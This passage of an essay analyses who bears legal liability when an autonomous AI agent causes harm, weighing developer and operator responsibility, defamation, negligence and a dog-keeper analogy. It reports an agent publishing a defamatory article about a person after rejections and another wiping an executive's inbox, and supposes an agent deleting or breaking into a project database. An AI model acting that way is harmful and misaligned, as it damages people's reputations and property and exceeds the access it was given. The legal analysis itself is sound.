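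A developer's test results would affect the developer's responsibility more than the operator's. Suppose tests had shown that a model publishes an attack after 1 in every 1,000 rejections. An operator whose agent collects 20 rejections faces about a 2% chance of an attack. If all the agents running on the model collect 100,000 rejections in total, the developer should expect about 100 attacks. The developer could not call that unforeseeable, and failing to correct the model or warn anyone would look careless. A hobbyist operator might never have seen the results, although a private log would still have been a sensible precaution because it would have taken almost no effort. But Shambaugh would also have to prove that this developer's model wrote the article, and the operator's records might be the only evidence of which model was used.

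If the agent had deleted the project's database instead of damaging someone's reputation, defamation would not apply and negligence would become the main claim. The comparison with animals would also fit better, since deleting a database is more like an animal breaking china in a shop. Some courts might not treat lost data as property damage, and the project would then face the limits on claims for pure economic loss.

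Much would then depend on how the agent reached the database. If the maintainers had given it access, they would share the fault. If it had broken in, the operator could argue that a break-in was an unforeseeable kind of act for a program that fixes bugs. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI agent wrote and published hit piece* mentions a real deletion, in which OpenClaw wiped the email inbox of an AI executive at Meta. If she was running the agent herself, she was like an owner bitten by her own dog. Deleted data can also be restored from a backup, but the agent's apology did not remove the article from Google.

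### A dog with written instructions

The operator wrote, "I do not know why MJ Rathbun decided" to attack. The animal comparison is useful here because it shows that not knowing why is no excuse, and that what matters is what the operator should have expected. It also explains why leaving the agent running after 11 February was worse than starting it.

The comparison with a dog is less useful for judging how the operator set the agent up, because a keeper can't give a dog written instructions not to stand down or ask it to write about people. The operator is more like a newspaper editor who hires an opinionated columnist and prints every column unread, and defamation law applies to that editor. Since the harm consisted of words about a named person, a court would have to stop using the dog comparison at that point and ask who published the words, whether they were false, and whether anyone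 should have checked them.
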